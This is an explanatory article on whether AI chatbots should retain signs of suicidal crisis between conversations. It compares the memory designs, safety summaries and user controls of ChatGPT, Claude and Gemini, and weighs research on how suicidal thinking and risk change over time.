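# Should a chatbot remember signs of crisis? Risk signals, consent and retention across conversations

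## What chatbots carry between conversations, and what counts as a risk signal

A chatbot with memory carries information about a user from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both have memory features. Most of what they carry is mundane, such as a job, a diet or a preference for short answers. But people also tell chatbots that they want to die, and memory features can retain that too. Suicide research, data-protection law and clinical record-keeping all bear on whether a chatbot should retain this information, with whose agreement and for how long, and their implications sometimes conflict.

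Few people first open a general-purpose chatbot because they are in crisis. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes users who begin with everyday queries and disclose something sensitive only after they have come to trust the chatbot, when it may already hold months of ordinary detail about them. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

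*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports survey answers from 202 people with recent mental health problems. Fear of burdening people they loved, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control led them to AI more often than lack of access to care did. People with those fears have good reason to care what a chatbot keeps from their conversations.

### One user, four moments

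Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday evening that she is thinking of ending her life and has a date in mind. The chatbot replies with a helpline number. It doesn't need memory for this, because everything she has written is in the conversation. The difficulty is deciding whether the software should save anything after she closes the window, and whether she must agree to it first, on an evening when she is in poor shape to weigh up a privacy setting.

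On Thursday she opens a new chat and asks for help rehoming her dog. People often ask this because of a new baby, an allergy or a landlord. But she named a date three days earlier, so she may be putting her affairs in order. She may also just be moving. Should the model have Monday's conversation in view when it answers, and if so, how much should that change the reply?

Six months later she has recovered and wants help with a job application. Does the record from Monday still exist? If so, should it affect how the chatbot helps with her cover letter?

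Later still, someone else wants her records, such as a lawyer in a custody dispute or a relative who has got hold of her laptop. By then she may have forgotten that the records exist. The questions now are who can read them and whether the company should still have them.

### How text gets from one chat to the next

A large language model, the program that produces a chatbot's replies, retains nothing between conversations. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns text into more text, and chatting with it does not change them. For each reply, the surrounding software gives the model a block of text containing the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's newest message, and the model computes a continuation. Even within a single chat, the model can use earlier messages only because they are in that block. So if a reply on Thursday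 draws on a conversation from Monday, some program stored text from that conversation and put it, or something derived from it, into Thursday's block.

There are four usual ways for a chatbot to carry information between conversations. Some of what outsiders know about them comes from reverse engineering of commercial products. Min and colleagues used such accounts, along with published technical reports, to build a memory system for their experiments.

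The simplest way to carry information between conversations is to save a list of facts about the user. In Min and colleagues' version, the model can add or remove facts at the end of each session. An allowlist, which defines what the software may store, keeps incidental remarks out. Each entry is dated so that the model can reason about how much time has passed. If the allowlist included pets and jobs but not moods, the chatbot would have the name of the woman's dog on Thursday but nothing about Monday.

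Running summaries are short digests of recent chats. Accounts of commercial products describe a brief, dated list of these digests, which the software adds to each new chat without searching for the relevant ones. Monday's digest would probably still be on the list on Thursday. How long it stayed would depend on how much she used the product, rather than on anyone's decision about how long to keep it. It might drop off by the weekend if she opened ten chats a day, but still be there when she came to write the job application if she used the product only occasionally.

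Search over past chats looks through old transcripts for passages that resemble the new request, either in their wording or by a numerical measure of similar meaning. This works well for finding a recipe from last month, but badly for Thursday's question about rehoming a dog, which resembles other talk about dogs far more than it resembles a message about wanting to die. Six months later, the opposite could happen. If she asks how to explain a gap in her employment, the search might well turn up messages about the weeks when she could not work and why.

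Retrieved material must fit into limited space. Min and colleagues allowed 6,144 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is somewhere over four thousand English words. Their software filled this space with a core profile first, then session summaries, then notes arranged by topic. It labeled all of this as background so that the model would not treat it as a new message. They caution that designs for general consumer use may not transfer to a support setting, where facts about a user can be sensitive and can change.

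The contents of safety logs and classifier scores need never reach the model that writes the reply. Anthropic's post on protecting users' well-being describes a classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. When Anthropic's classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner pointing to crisis support appears. Some systems also involve people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which automated systems and trained reviewers look for serious concerns, after which someone the user has nominated may be notified. These checks can leave a record with the company, perhaps a timestamped score or a reviewer's note. The company could therefore have a record of Monday's conversation that played no part in the chatbot's reply on Thursday.

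OpenAI acknowledged a gap of this sort in August 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company was researching how to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. In May 2026, OpenAI described its answer, the safety summary, which is a short, factual, time-limited note written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT uses the note only where it bears on a serious safety concern. Because this safety record reaches the model, it blurs the line between logs and memory.

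### What counts as a risk signal

A risk signal is anything in a conversation that suggests the user may harm themselves, whether stated outright or inferred from context. This definition covers signals that a memory system should treat quite differently from one another.

Monday's message is a statement, while Thursday's request supports at most an inference, and a weak one without Monday's message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something very different alongside earlier signs of distress. Many messages fall between a direct statement and a request like Thursday's. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) presents categories of mental health crisis developed with practitioners and people with lived experience. Its category for suicidal ideation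 includes both active thoughts of ending one's life and passive ones, such as wishing not to exist, and the paper notes that either may appear as hopelessness or a preoccupation with death.

They then ran five language models on 2,046 user messages. Several were generally reliable when the user disclosed a crisis explicitly, but all handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and some were small, cheap versions, so newer ones may well do better. The test also gave the models isolated messages, without the history that might have clarified ambiguous ones.

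The difference matters more once software stores the result. A note that the user "said she had a date in mind" records her words, which anyone could check against the transcript, while a note that she "appears suicidal" records a program's conclusion. Someone who reads the second note a year later, without the conversation, cannot tell whether it rests on Monday's message or on a question about a dog.

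Self-harm needs separate handling too. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues give it its own category, for people who injure themselves with no intention of dying, often to relieve emotional pain. It is still a risk signal under the definition above, but a record that labeled such a person "suicidal" would be wrong, and the error could carry over into later conversations.

Risk signals also differ in how long they remain true. Having a date in mind for suicide is a state that may pass, but having lived through a suicidal crisis remains part of a person's history. *Between Help and Harm* separates a crisis, which is acute and may call for an urgent response, from a longer-term disorder, which clinicians diagnose from patterns of symptoms over time. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, uses a finer scale. Its rubric puts passive thoughts of death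 at level 1 if they are clearly in the past and at level 2 if they are current. Levels 3 and 4 are active crisis, which passive thoughts reach only when combined with something more, such as planning or preparation. The rubric does not flag past self-harm that the user reports managing. A user with a date in mind would presumably be rated in the upper levels, but not for a remark six months later about having had a terrible spring.

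Min and colleagues track the same movement as a series of states: acute, settling, open (to next steps) and rebuilding. A user moves up one state after two separate messages show signs of progress, and any new crisis returns them to acute. Because users move between these states, an undated note can become false. "User is suicidal" may have been accurate on Monday evening but is false by the time of the job application. A dated note, such as "On Monday 2 March, user said she was thinking of ending her life", stays true, and a later reader, human or machine, can judge how relevant it still is.

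Finally, mentions of death or self-harm may not mean that the user is at risk. People ask chatbots how to help a friend in crisis, write novels in which a character dies, and say that they died laughing. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real transcripts, coders looking for chatbot replies that validate a user's feelings about self-harm must exclude figures of speech and self-harm that does not concern the user. They must also distinguish a poem that the chatbot addresses to the user from one that it drafts for the user to send to someone else.

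Companies deliberately look for more than signs that the user is at risk. According to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the company's detection systems also look for users who want guidance on helping a third party in distress, and for fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. This is sensible for showing a banner, because the worried friend may need the helpline number and the novelist is barely inconvenienced. But if software saved every such detection as a fact about the account holder, both would acquire a record of suicide risk that has nothing to do with them. A detector tuned for showing banners is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to remember, unless something else establishes whose risk it has found.

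### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week write something that explicitly points to a possible plan or intention to end their life. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people, the figure given in Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025).

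OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, which includes hints and passing thoughts. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.15%, which is a share of people and covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The woman's Monday conversation would count toward the 0.15%, but her Thursday conversation would not, and neither would a user who wishes not to exist but has no plan.

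Neither number counts people whom a clinician has judged to be at risk. OpenAI calls the analysis initial and warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the result considerably. It also concedes that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post does not give the number of false alarms within the 0.15% or the number of people the system missed.

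OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate, but its user numbers have grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put them at more than 900 million a week in February, and Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that an OpenAI product lead gave a figure of 1.2 billion on November 2. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 1.8 million people a week. This figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate, because the models, the users and probably the detection methods have all changed since then.

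A weekly count is also a poor guide to how many records a memory system would hold, because records accumulate over the retention period, the time a company keeps a record before deleting or reviewing it. Suppose a chatbot had kept a note for 26 weeks on every user in OpenAI's October 2025 count, and the count had stayed the same each week. It would have held 1.2 million notes at any one time if the same people had shown the signs every week, and about 31 million, or roughly one for every 26 weekly users, if they had been different people each week. The real number would lie somewhere in between, but it can't be worked out from OpenAI's figures.

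## Memory for personalization and memory for safety

A chatbot company could store the sentence "On Monday she said she was thinking of ending her life" for two different reasons. The sentence might be part of a profile, along with her job and the name of her dog. This is personalization memory, meaning facts about a user that a chatbot stores to make later replies more fitting or convenient. Or the company might store the sentence only so that later replies can take account of a serious risk. This is safety memory.

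The reason for storing a sentence affects how the software should treat it afterwards. Personalization memory is useful in many conversations, so it makes sense to consult it routinely and keep it until the user deletes it. If she turns it off, she loses some convenience and nobody else has much cause to object. Safety memory should go unused in almost every conversation, and it becomes misleading once the danger has passed. It is also harder to say who should control it, because someone who has decided to die may want it off so that nothing interferes.

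### What ends up in ordinary memory

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's ordinary memory should keep Monday's message out. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes rules against storing short-lived facts, or sensitive data such as health information, unless the user asks. A suicidal crisis is usually short-lived and certainly sensitive. The researchers also examined what ChatGPT had actually stored.

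Eighty regular ChatGPT users obtained copies of their chat histories under EU data-protection law and donated them to the researchers. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the messages behind these entries for words such as "remember" or "save" and found an explicit request in only 4% of cases. A keyword search will miss some requests, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that ChatGPT saved almost all of the entries without being asked.

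About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, which is a broad category. Nearly three quarters of these recorded a desire, which could be a preference or a goal, and only 14% recorded an emotion. Entries recording an emotion made up about 7% of all entries, or roughly 150. One of them said that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

Another 7% (the two groups may overlap) contained special-category data, which EU law forbids companies to process unless a listed exception applies. Health data was the most common kind. Although these entries were few, 35% of participants had health information in their memory. The paper does not separate suicide or self-harm from other health matters, and a food allergy would count too.

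A language model did the labeling. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand, the model agreed with them 93% of the time on the psychological categories but only 74% on the legal ones, so the 52% figure is more reliable than the 7% figure. The study also had few participants, and nearly three quarters of them were men.

Dash and colleagues also found that most entries were true to the conversations. Their automated judge rated 5% of the entries as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although the support for some of these may have been in an uploaded file that the judge did not have. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess and does no harm if it is wrong. A similar guess could do harm if it recorded a user as at risk of suicide because they asked about rehoming a dog.

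The study covers a design that OpenAI now calls legacy saved memories, a list of separate facts. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the newer version continually updates a broader summary instead. The study's percentages may not apply to that version. OpenAI still warns on that page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. OpenAI is more cautious with its healthcare customers, keeping the newer memory off by default and telling them not to enter patients' health information when using it.

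Ordinary memory might or might not contain something about Monday. If it does, nobody decided that the record was needed for her safety or set a date for removing it. It could happen to help on Thursday, but it could just as easily turn up six months later, when she wants help with a cover letter.

### How a safety summary works

OpenAI stores its safety summaries separately. The process starts when a conversation contains something that might matter later in what OpenAI calls "rare, high-risk situations", which for now are those involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary and how much of the earlier conversation is relevant.

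The specially trained model then writes the note. OpenAI wants the note to include only facts relevant to safety and not to serve as a general profile. A note about Monday might record what she said about ending her life and that she had a date in mind, but leave out her job.

Until the note expires, ChatGPT may use it if a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use these notes to respond more carefully, for example by calming the situation, refusing to give dangerous details or suggesting something safer. OpenAI reports that this improved replies in its own tests.

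Thursday's request shows why using the note in a reply is difficult. A question about rehoming a dog raises no safety concern by itself, so the software has to consider it together with the note. The software could give ChatGPT the note in every new chat until the note expires, or a separate program could compare each new request with the note and pass the note on only when the combination looks worrying. The first option is simpler, but it gives the model the note about Monday even when she asks for a pasta recipe. OpenAI has not explained which it uses.

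Even if ChatGPT receives the note, most of the responses that OpenAI lists fit her request poorly. Advice about rehoming a dog isn't dangerous, so ChatGPT has no reason to refuse. Guiding people toward support, which OpenAI also mentions, fits better. ChatGPT could answer the question and ask how she has been since Monday.

The same system handles people who may be a danger to others, so a user who has described a plan to hurt a colleague could have a safety summary too. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Protecting a user from herself and protecting other people from her are different purposes, and she might accept a note for one but object to a note for the other.

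OpenAI also has other checks that look beyond a single message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two weeks before the post on safety summaries, describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, and trained reviewers who then consider the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior over time. The reviewers deal mainly with violence. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. For users at risk of harming themselves, OpenAI describes offering crisis resources, encouraging them to contact professionals or people they trust and, in rare cases, notifying the parents of a teenager with a linked account. OpenAI uses these reviews to decide what action the company should take, whereas it uses safety summaries to shape ChatGPT's reply. It does not say in either post whether reviewers can read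 the summaries.

### What the user can switch off

Users have a fair amount of control over ChatGPT's ordinary memory. They can read a summary of it, correct it and delete items. To remove all mention of Monday, the woman would have to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, then check her files and connected apps for other mentions. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the source.

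None of these controls turns off the safety use. OpenAI says turning off memory or personalization leaves "limited safety and security uses of context" in place, and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, another help page, repeats the point. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* extends it to temporary chats, which stay out of a user's history and create no memories. Before starting a temporary chat, a user can choose a setting that excludes existing memories. Someone who wanted to ask about her dog without reference to anything she had written before would probably choose this setting, but ChatGPT could still take into account what she wrote on Monday.

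The help pages are less clear about the opposite case, in which Monday's conversation was the temporary one. OpenAI says temporary chats do not create or update memories. But it treats safety context as separate from memory, so it remains unclear whether a temporary chat can lead to a safety summary. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the chat itself for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

There may be good reasons for a safety measure that users cannot turn off, and whether they are good enough is partly a legal question. But the missing details matter more when users cannot opt out, because a user who dislikes the arrangement can do little except stop using the product or stop confiding in it.

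OpenAI has not published how long a summary lasts. One that expired after two days would be no help later in the week, and one that lasted a year could still exist when the user applied for a job. OpenAI has also not published the threshold for writing a summary, so a user who sometimes wishes not to exist, but has no plan, cannot tell whether ChatGPT keeps one about that. It has published average scores for the summaries' accuracy and relevance but no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many summaries are about a novelist or a worried friend.

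It is also unclear whether users can see, correct or delete a summary, because the help pages explain how to do this for ordinary memory but not for safety context. They also don't explain what happens to a summary when the user deletes the conversation behind it. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources under a reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. If ChatGPT asked the woman on Thursday whether she was safe, she might well guess why, unless it had misread a short story she was writing. In that case, she might have no idea what had prompted the question and no way to correct the summary.

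### Claude's sensitive-topics setting

Anthropic lets users decide whether Claude remembers sensitive topics. Its August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes a setting, off by default, for topics such as health, religion and politics. In Anthropic's example, a user might turn it on so that Claude can take a gluten allergy into account when suggesting recipes. The purpose is clearly personalization. Anthropic does not mention suicidal thoughts when describing the setting, but they would presumably count as health.

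Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains how this works. The first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, it shows a notice offering to turn on a setting that allows it to save sensitive topics. If the user accepts, the setting applies from then on, and Claude does not go back over earlier conversations. Claude shows a new notice each time it saves a sensitive item, so that the user can review what it has stored. On older versions of the mobile app, which cannot display these notices, Claude does not save sensitive items. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved.

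This careful design suits an allergy, but it works less well for the woman's conversation on Monday evening. If she had never mentioned her health to Claude before, the offer to remember sensitive topics could appear while she was writing about ending her life. She would have to decide then about a setting that also covers her religion and politics, because Anthropic describes one switch for all sensitive topics. To let Claude remember an allergy but not a crisis, she would have to delete the entry about the crisis afterwards.

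Claude's memory excludes some information even if the user asks to save it, such as government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Suicidal thoughts are not excluded, although a record of them could also do serious harm if someone misused it.

A user could easily misunderstand some of the other controls. Pausing memory stops Claude from using it but keeps everything already there, including sensitive items. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories Claude made from it. If the woman had turned the setting on and later deleted Monday's chat, Claude's memory of that chat would remain until she deleted the memory too. She could find it in Claude's settings, which list everything in its memory by topic.

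Search over past chats has a separate setting. On paid plans, Anthropic turns it on by default, and Claude can look through old conversations when the user asks. These would include Monday's conversation, even if she had never allowed sensitive memories, unless she had used an incognito chat or deleted the conversation. When Claude uses an old chat, it shows the search and links to the source. A user who has left sensitive topics off might reasonably think that Claude keeps nothing about her health, but that setting only covers memory, and Claude can still find the earlier conversation through search.

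On Thursday, then, Claude's memory under default settings would probably include the dog but not Monday's conversation about suicide. A question about rehoming is unlikely to make Claude search for that conversation, so it would give ordinary advice. If the woman had turned on memory for sensitive topics, Claude might have a memory of Monday and could respond more carefully. But it would still have that memory when she asked about the cover letter, because Anthropic describes no expiry date for memories in personal accounts. Memories do expire in some workplace accounts, where the employer has set a retention period.

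Anthropic does not appear to have documented any safety memory that carries signs of crisis from one conversation to another. Its published safeguards, including the classifier and the crisis banner, work on the conversation in progress. Anthropic says it may retain content that its safety systems have flagged, but it does not say that Claude can see this content later.

Claude seems to keep track of a crisis within one conversation. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested it with accounts representing teenagers, both with and without memory. When testers signaled a crisis, Claude offered sources of help and stayed on the subject if they tried to change it. If the woman had asked about her dog in the same chat on Monday, Claude would probably have connected the question to what she had already said. When she opens a new chat on Thursday, Claude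 no longer has the information it would need to do that.

Google's published controls for Gemini also concern personalization. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can tell Gemini what to remember, and how to edit, delete or turn off what it holds. Its examples are a preference for vegetarian recipes, not owning a car and being an English teacher. Few people would think to add Monday's message to such a list. If Gemini took the message into account on Thursday, it would more likely be because it had drawn on the earlier chat than because the user had asked it to remember.

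### Should current distress outlast the session?

General-purpose chatbots mostly remember things for convenience. A mental health app also has reason to track how someone is doing over weeks or months. In *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity* (August 2026), Jewell, McAlister and colleagues proposed a framework for memory in such apps. They argue that a chatbot can remember that a user often talks about stress at work without any record of whether the stress is getting worse. A chatbot with that kind of memory feels attentive but could still miss the user's decline.

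They divide memory into four types according to what it holds:

- Episodic memory holds events with dates, such as an argument or a week of bad sleep.
- Pattern memory holds habits that show up across several sessions, such as withdrawing from friends when in a low mood.
- Semantic memory holds background that rarely changes, such as caring for a sick parent.
- State-responsive memory holds the user's condition at this moment, including any sign of acute risk.

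Each type has its own rules for when an entry should fade. An event should count for less as it gets older. A pattern begins as a candidate and should become established only after it has recurred in several sessions and more than one kind of evidence supports it. Users' reports about themselves count for more than the software's inferences. A pattern should weaken if a later session contradicts it, so that the software does not label people permanently on old evidence. Background facts need occasional confirmation from the user.

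When the user's current state shows serious risk, it takes priority over everything else, and the software should turn to crisis support. But Jewell and colleagues say the software should keep this state only for the session, and they warn against treating it as just another entry in episodic memory. Keeping any part of it longer requires an explicit reason and separate rules for handling it.

By default, then, the app should drop Monday's assessment that she is in acute danger when she closes the window. Unless someone has made a separate case for keeping the assessment, the app will not have it on Thursday, and the question about the dog will look ordinary.

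The framework is less clear about whether an app may keep a record of the conversation. Its examples of episodic memory include moments of distress and things the user has disclosed, and Monday's message is both. An app could follow the rules by discarding the judgment that she is at high risk now, yet still keep a dated entry that she spoke of ending her life. That may be a sensible distinction, since the judgment might stop being true but the entry would not. Even so, the rule about sessions protects her less than it first seems to. The entry could also include the date she had in mind for ending her life, which is part of what happened on Monday but also the most urgent fact about her current state.

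OpenAI's safety summary looks like the kind of exception the framework allows, because it keeps information about a crisis beyond one conversation for a stated reason and a limited time. But it falls short of the framework's rules for handling that information. Jewell and colleagues want users to be able to view and correct memories, ask for memories about risk to be deleted, find out why the software used a particular memory, and consent separately to different types. OpenAI describes none of these controls for its summaries.

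Nobody has tested whether an app built on the proposed framework helps people more than one with a single undivided memory. The paper's only worked example is Yuna, a mental health app for workplaces. Three of the six authors work for Yuna, and the other three work for a company that Yuna paid for scientific services. They disclose these ties and say the example is not evidence that the approach works. The rule about sessions, at least, is not obviously self-serving, since a vendor following it would keep less data.

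### Passing on a warning without the words

A safety system could also keep much less than a note. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a design the company previewed in August 2026. OpenAI promises some business customers that it will not retain their prompts or the model's responses, which makes it hard to notice a danger that only shows across several requests. Some providers respond to this problem by requiring data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention from businesses that use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

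Under OpenAI's design, the content stays on computers that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a risk, OpenAI's staff receive an alert that gives its category and severity but none of the text. The customer gets the full alert, can check it against its own records, and can share more with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

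The system is for business customers and is aimed mainly at misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack, and notes that consumer ChatGPT accounts are not included. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September 2026, but it does not appear to be public yet, so it is hard to judge how well the design protects the content.

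Like the requests in that cyberattack, Thursday's question is harmless alone but means more beside an earlier one. A consumer chatbot that borrowed the idea would keep only a dated entry from Monday reading "suicide risk, high". The entry would have to reach the model that writes the reply. OpenAI's system instead sends its alerts to the company, which decides whether to take action against an account. If the model did receive the entry, those few words would probably be enough for the chatbot to answer the question about the dog and ask how she is.

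They would not be enough for much more, because they would not show that she had named a date or whether it had already passed. A relative who found the entry would learn less than from the transcript, but would still learn what she would most want to keep private. A bare label is also harder to challenge than a note. A business that receives an alert can look at the original requests and see whether the software misread them. The woman could check the label only if the company showed it to her and she still had Monday's conversation to compare it with. If she had deleted the chat out of shame, only the program's conclusion would remain.

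## How long a sign of crisis stays informative

The woman's message on Monday evening was good evidence that she was in danger then. Its value as evidence on Thursday, or six months later, is harder to judge. Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours, but the risk of dying by suicide stays above average for months or years after a crisis. A chatbot that remembers the message needs to allow for both.

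### Suicidal thinking changes within hours

For a long time, researchers mostly asked people to recall their suicidal thoughts over weeks or years, which could not show how those thoughts change during a day. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) instead sent questions to people's phones several times a day. For 28 days, they followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. They also followed 36 psychiatric inpatients at risk of suicide throughout their hospital stays, which averaged about ten days.

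In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings of suicidal thoughts differed from the rating a few hours earlier by at least a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings are spread), and almost everyone had at least one swing that large. Hopelessness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden also varied. They tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were high, but did little to predict how those thoughts would change over the next few hours. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 studies that used this kind of repeated questioning, also found that suicidal thoughts vary substantially over time.

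Suicidal thoughts can change a lot within a few hours. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days. They sent five surveys a day and, on some days, bursts of short surveys ten minutes apart. Participants rated their desire to end their lives and their intent to do so, giving 20,255 responses. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. The researchers would have estimated that severe desire lasted 9.5 hours if they had used only the widely spaced surveys, but they estimated 1.4 hours from the ten-minute surveys.

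A person's current desire helped to predict their later desire for about 20 hours, while current intent helped to predict later intent for only two or three. The woman asks about her dog on Thursday, about 72 hours after Monday's message, so the strength of her feelings on Monday is a poor guide to their strength by then.

That doesn't mean the crisis is over, because in the same study periods of low desire lasted only about 19 hours on average before desire rose again. These participants had had suicidal thoughts on a median of 1,825 days, so someone in a first crisis may follow a different course. The study measured thoughts, not behavior, and Coppersmith and colleagues say it is unknown how such short swings relate to suicidal acts.

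People sometimes move toward crisis and back even faster, within a single conversation, according to Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for AI companies and clinicians. A note that the woman is in acute danger could be out of date before she closes the chat. But Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2023) report in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* that a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them two years later.

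### Risk stays raised for months or years

Long-term studies mostly count deaths and hospital visits. They often give suicide rates per 100,000 person-years, which is the number of suicides expected among 100,000 people if the rate held for a year.

Chung, Hadzi-Pavlovic and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis of suicide rates in the first week and the first month*, put the suicide rate among people leaving psychiatric hospitals at 2,950 per 100,000 person-years in the first week and 2,060 over the first month. At the second rate, about one patient in 580 would die by suicide during that month. The results varied widely between studies, and papers reporting high rates seem to have been more likely to be published. Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues (2026), in *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, cite a rate of about 494 between one and five years after discharge, which is far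 lower but still high.

Suicide risk is also highest soon after self-harm. *Suicide following presentation to hospital for non-fatal self-harm* (2019) followed 49,783 people who had attended five English hospitals after self-harm. Their suicide rate per 100,000 person-years was 1,787 in the first month and averaged 511 over the first year, which implies roughly 400 for the other eleven months. Over the whole study, which followed some people for up to 16 years, the rate was 163.

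At the first-year rate, about 0.5% of the English patients would have died by suicide within a year. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014) reviewed research from many countries in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* and estimated the figure at 1.6%, so the rate depends heavily on whom researchers study and where.

Repeated self-harm is far more common than suicide. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (Nguyen, Karemyr and colleagues, 2026) used Swedish registers to follow 77,647 people after their first hospital-treated self-harm at ages 10 to 24. About 17% harmed themselves again within a year, nearly half of them in the first month. About 0.3% died by suicide within the year.

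All these people had received hospital care, whereas the woman has typed a message, so it would be wrong to apply their rates to her. The shape of the curve, a steep fall over the first weeks followed by a long tail, may apply better, but this is an assumption because none of these studies followed people who had confided in a chatbot.

### Why English guidance rejects risk scores

A high suicide rate in a group is a poor predictor of whether any one member will die by suicide. Self-harm is the strongest known risk factor for suicide, yet only 703 of the patients in the English study, or 1.4%, had died by suicide when it ended.

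Franklin and colleagues' *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that risk factors predicted these outcomes only slightly better than chance. No broad category of risk factor did much better than the others. Kleiman and colleagues point out that less than 1% of this research looked at periods of a week or less, which is the period that matters when a user returns a few days after showing signs of crisis.

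Computers can combine many weak risk factors, but this has improved prediction less than one might hope. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The algorithms flagged between 45% and 82% of the people who went on to have one of these outcomes, and correctly did not flag between 91% and 95% of the rest. But only 6% to 17% of the people they flagged had the outcome. The review estimates that this share would be about 0.1% in populations where the outcome is rare.

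Clinicians' notes may not help much with timing either. Berge and colleagues examined the records of 140 people in Sweden who died by suicide within three months of leaving psychiatric hospital. At the last recorded consultation before discharge, doctors had noted an elevated risk for only 35 of them, and those 35 did not die significantly sooner than the others. Because the study included only people who died, it can't show whether the doctors' assessments predicted who would die by suicide. Berge and colleagues suggest prompt follow-up for everyone who leaves hospital, instead of trying to identify those who need it most.

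Guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) goes further, telling clinicians not to use risk scores, or categories such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that the scores are inaccurate and may lead clinicians to deny people care, and that the categories wrongly imply that risk is static.

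NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends this advice to all mental health practitioners in England. It reports that five of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day are in contact with mental health services, and that clinicians had assessed four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England calls this the low-risk paradox and takes it as evidence that risk categories do not work.

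The paradox is weaker evidence against risk ratings than it seems. Suppose clinicians rate 9,500 of 10,000 patients as low risk and 500 as high risk, and four people in the low-risk group and one in the high-risk group die by suicide. Four fifths of the deaths are in the low-risk group, but patients in the high-risk group were nearly five times as likely to die by suicide. The ratings therefore contain some information, but they wouldn't justify sending the 9,500 low-risk patients away without help.

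NHS England recommends a safety formulation instead of a category. The clinician and patient write it together, and it covers at least the person's current difficulty in staying safe, what makes them more likely to act on suicidal impulses, and what makes them less likely to. In the guidance's example, Jamil is at greater risk when he drinks or feels like a burden, while his brother, exercise and hopes for a new business make him safer.

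Not everyone accepts the ban on scores. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, point out that the evidence review behind NICE's advice included only two studies, neither of which tested whether using a risk tool changed patient outcomes. The committee relied mainly on its own experience, and NHS England then applied the advice to a wider population without a new review. A 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense supports screening with validated tools but leaves open whether prediction models reduce suicides.

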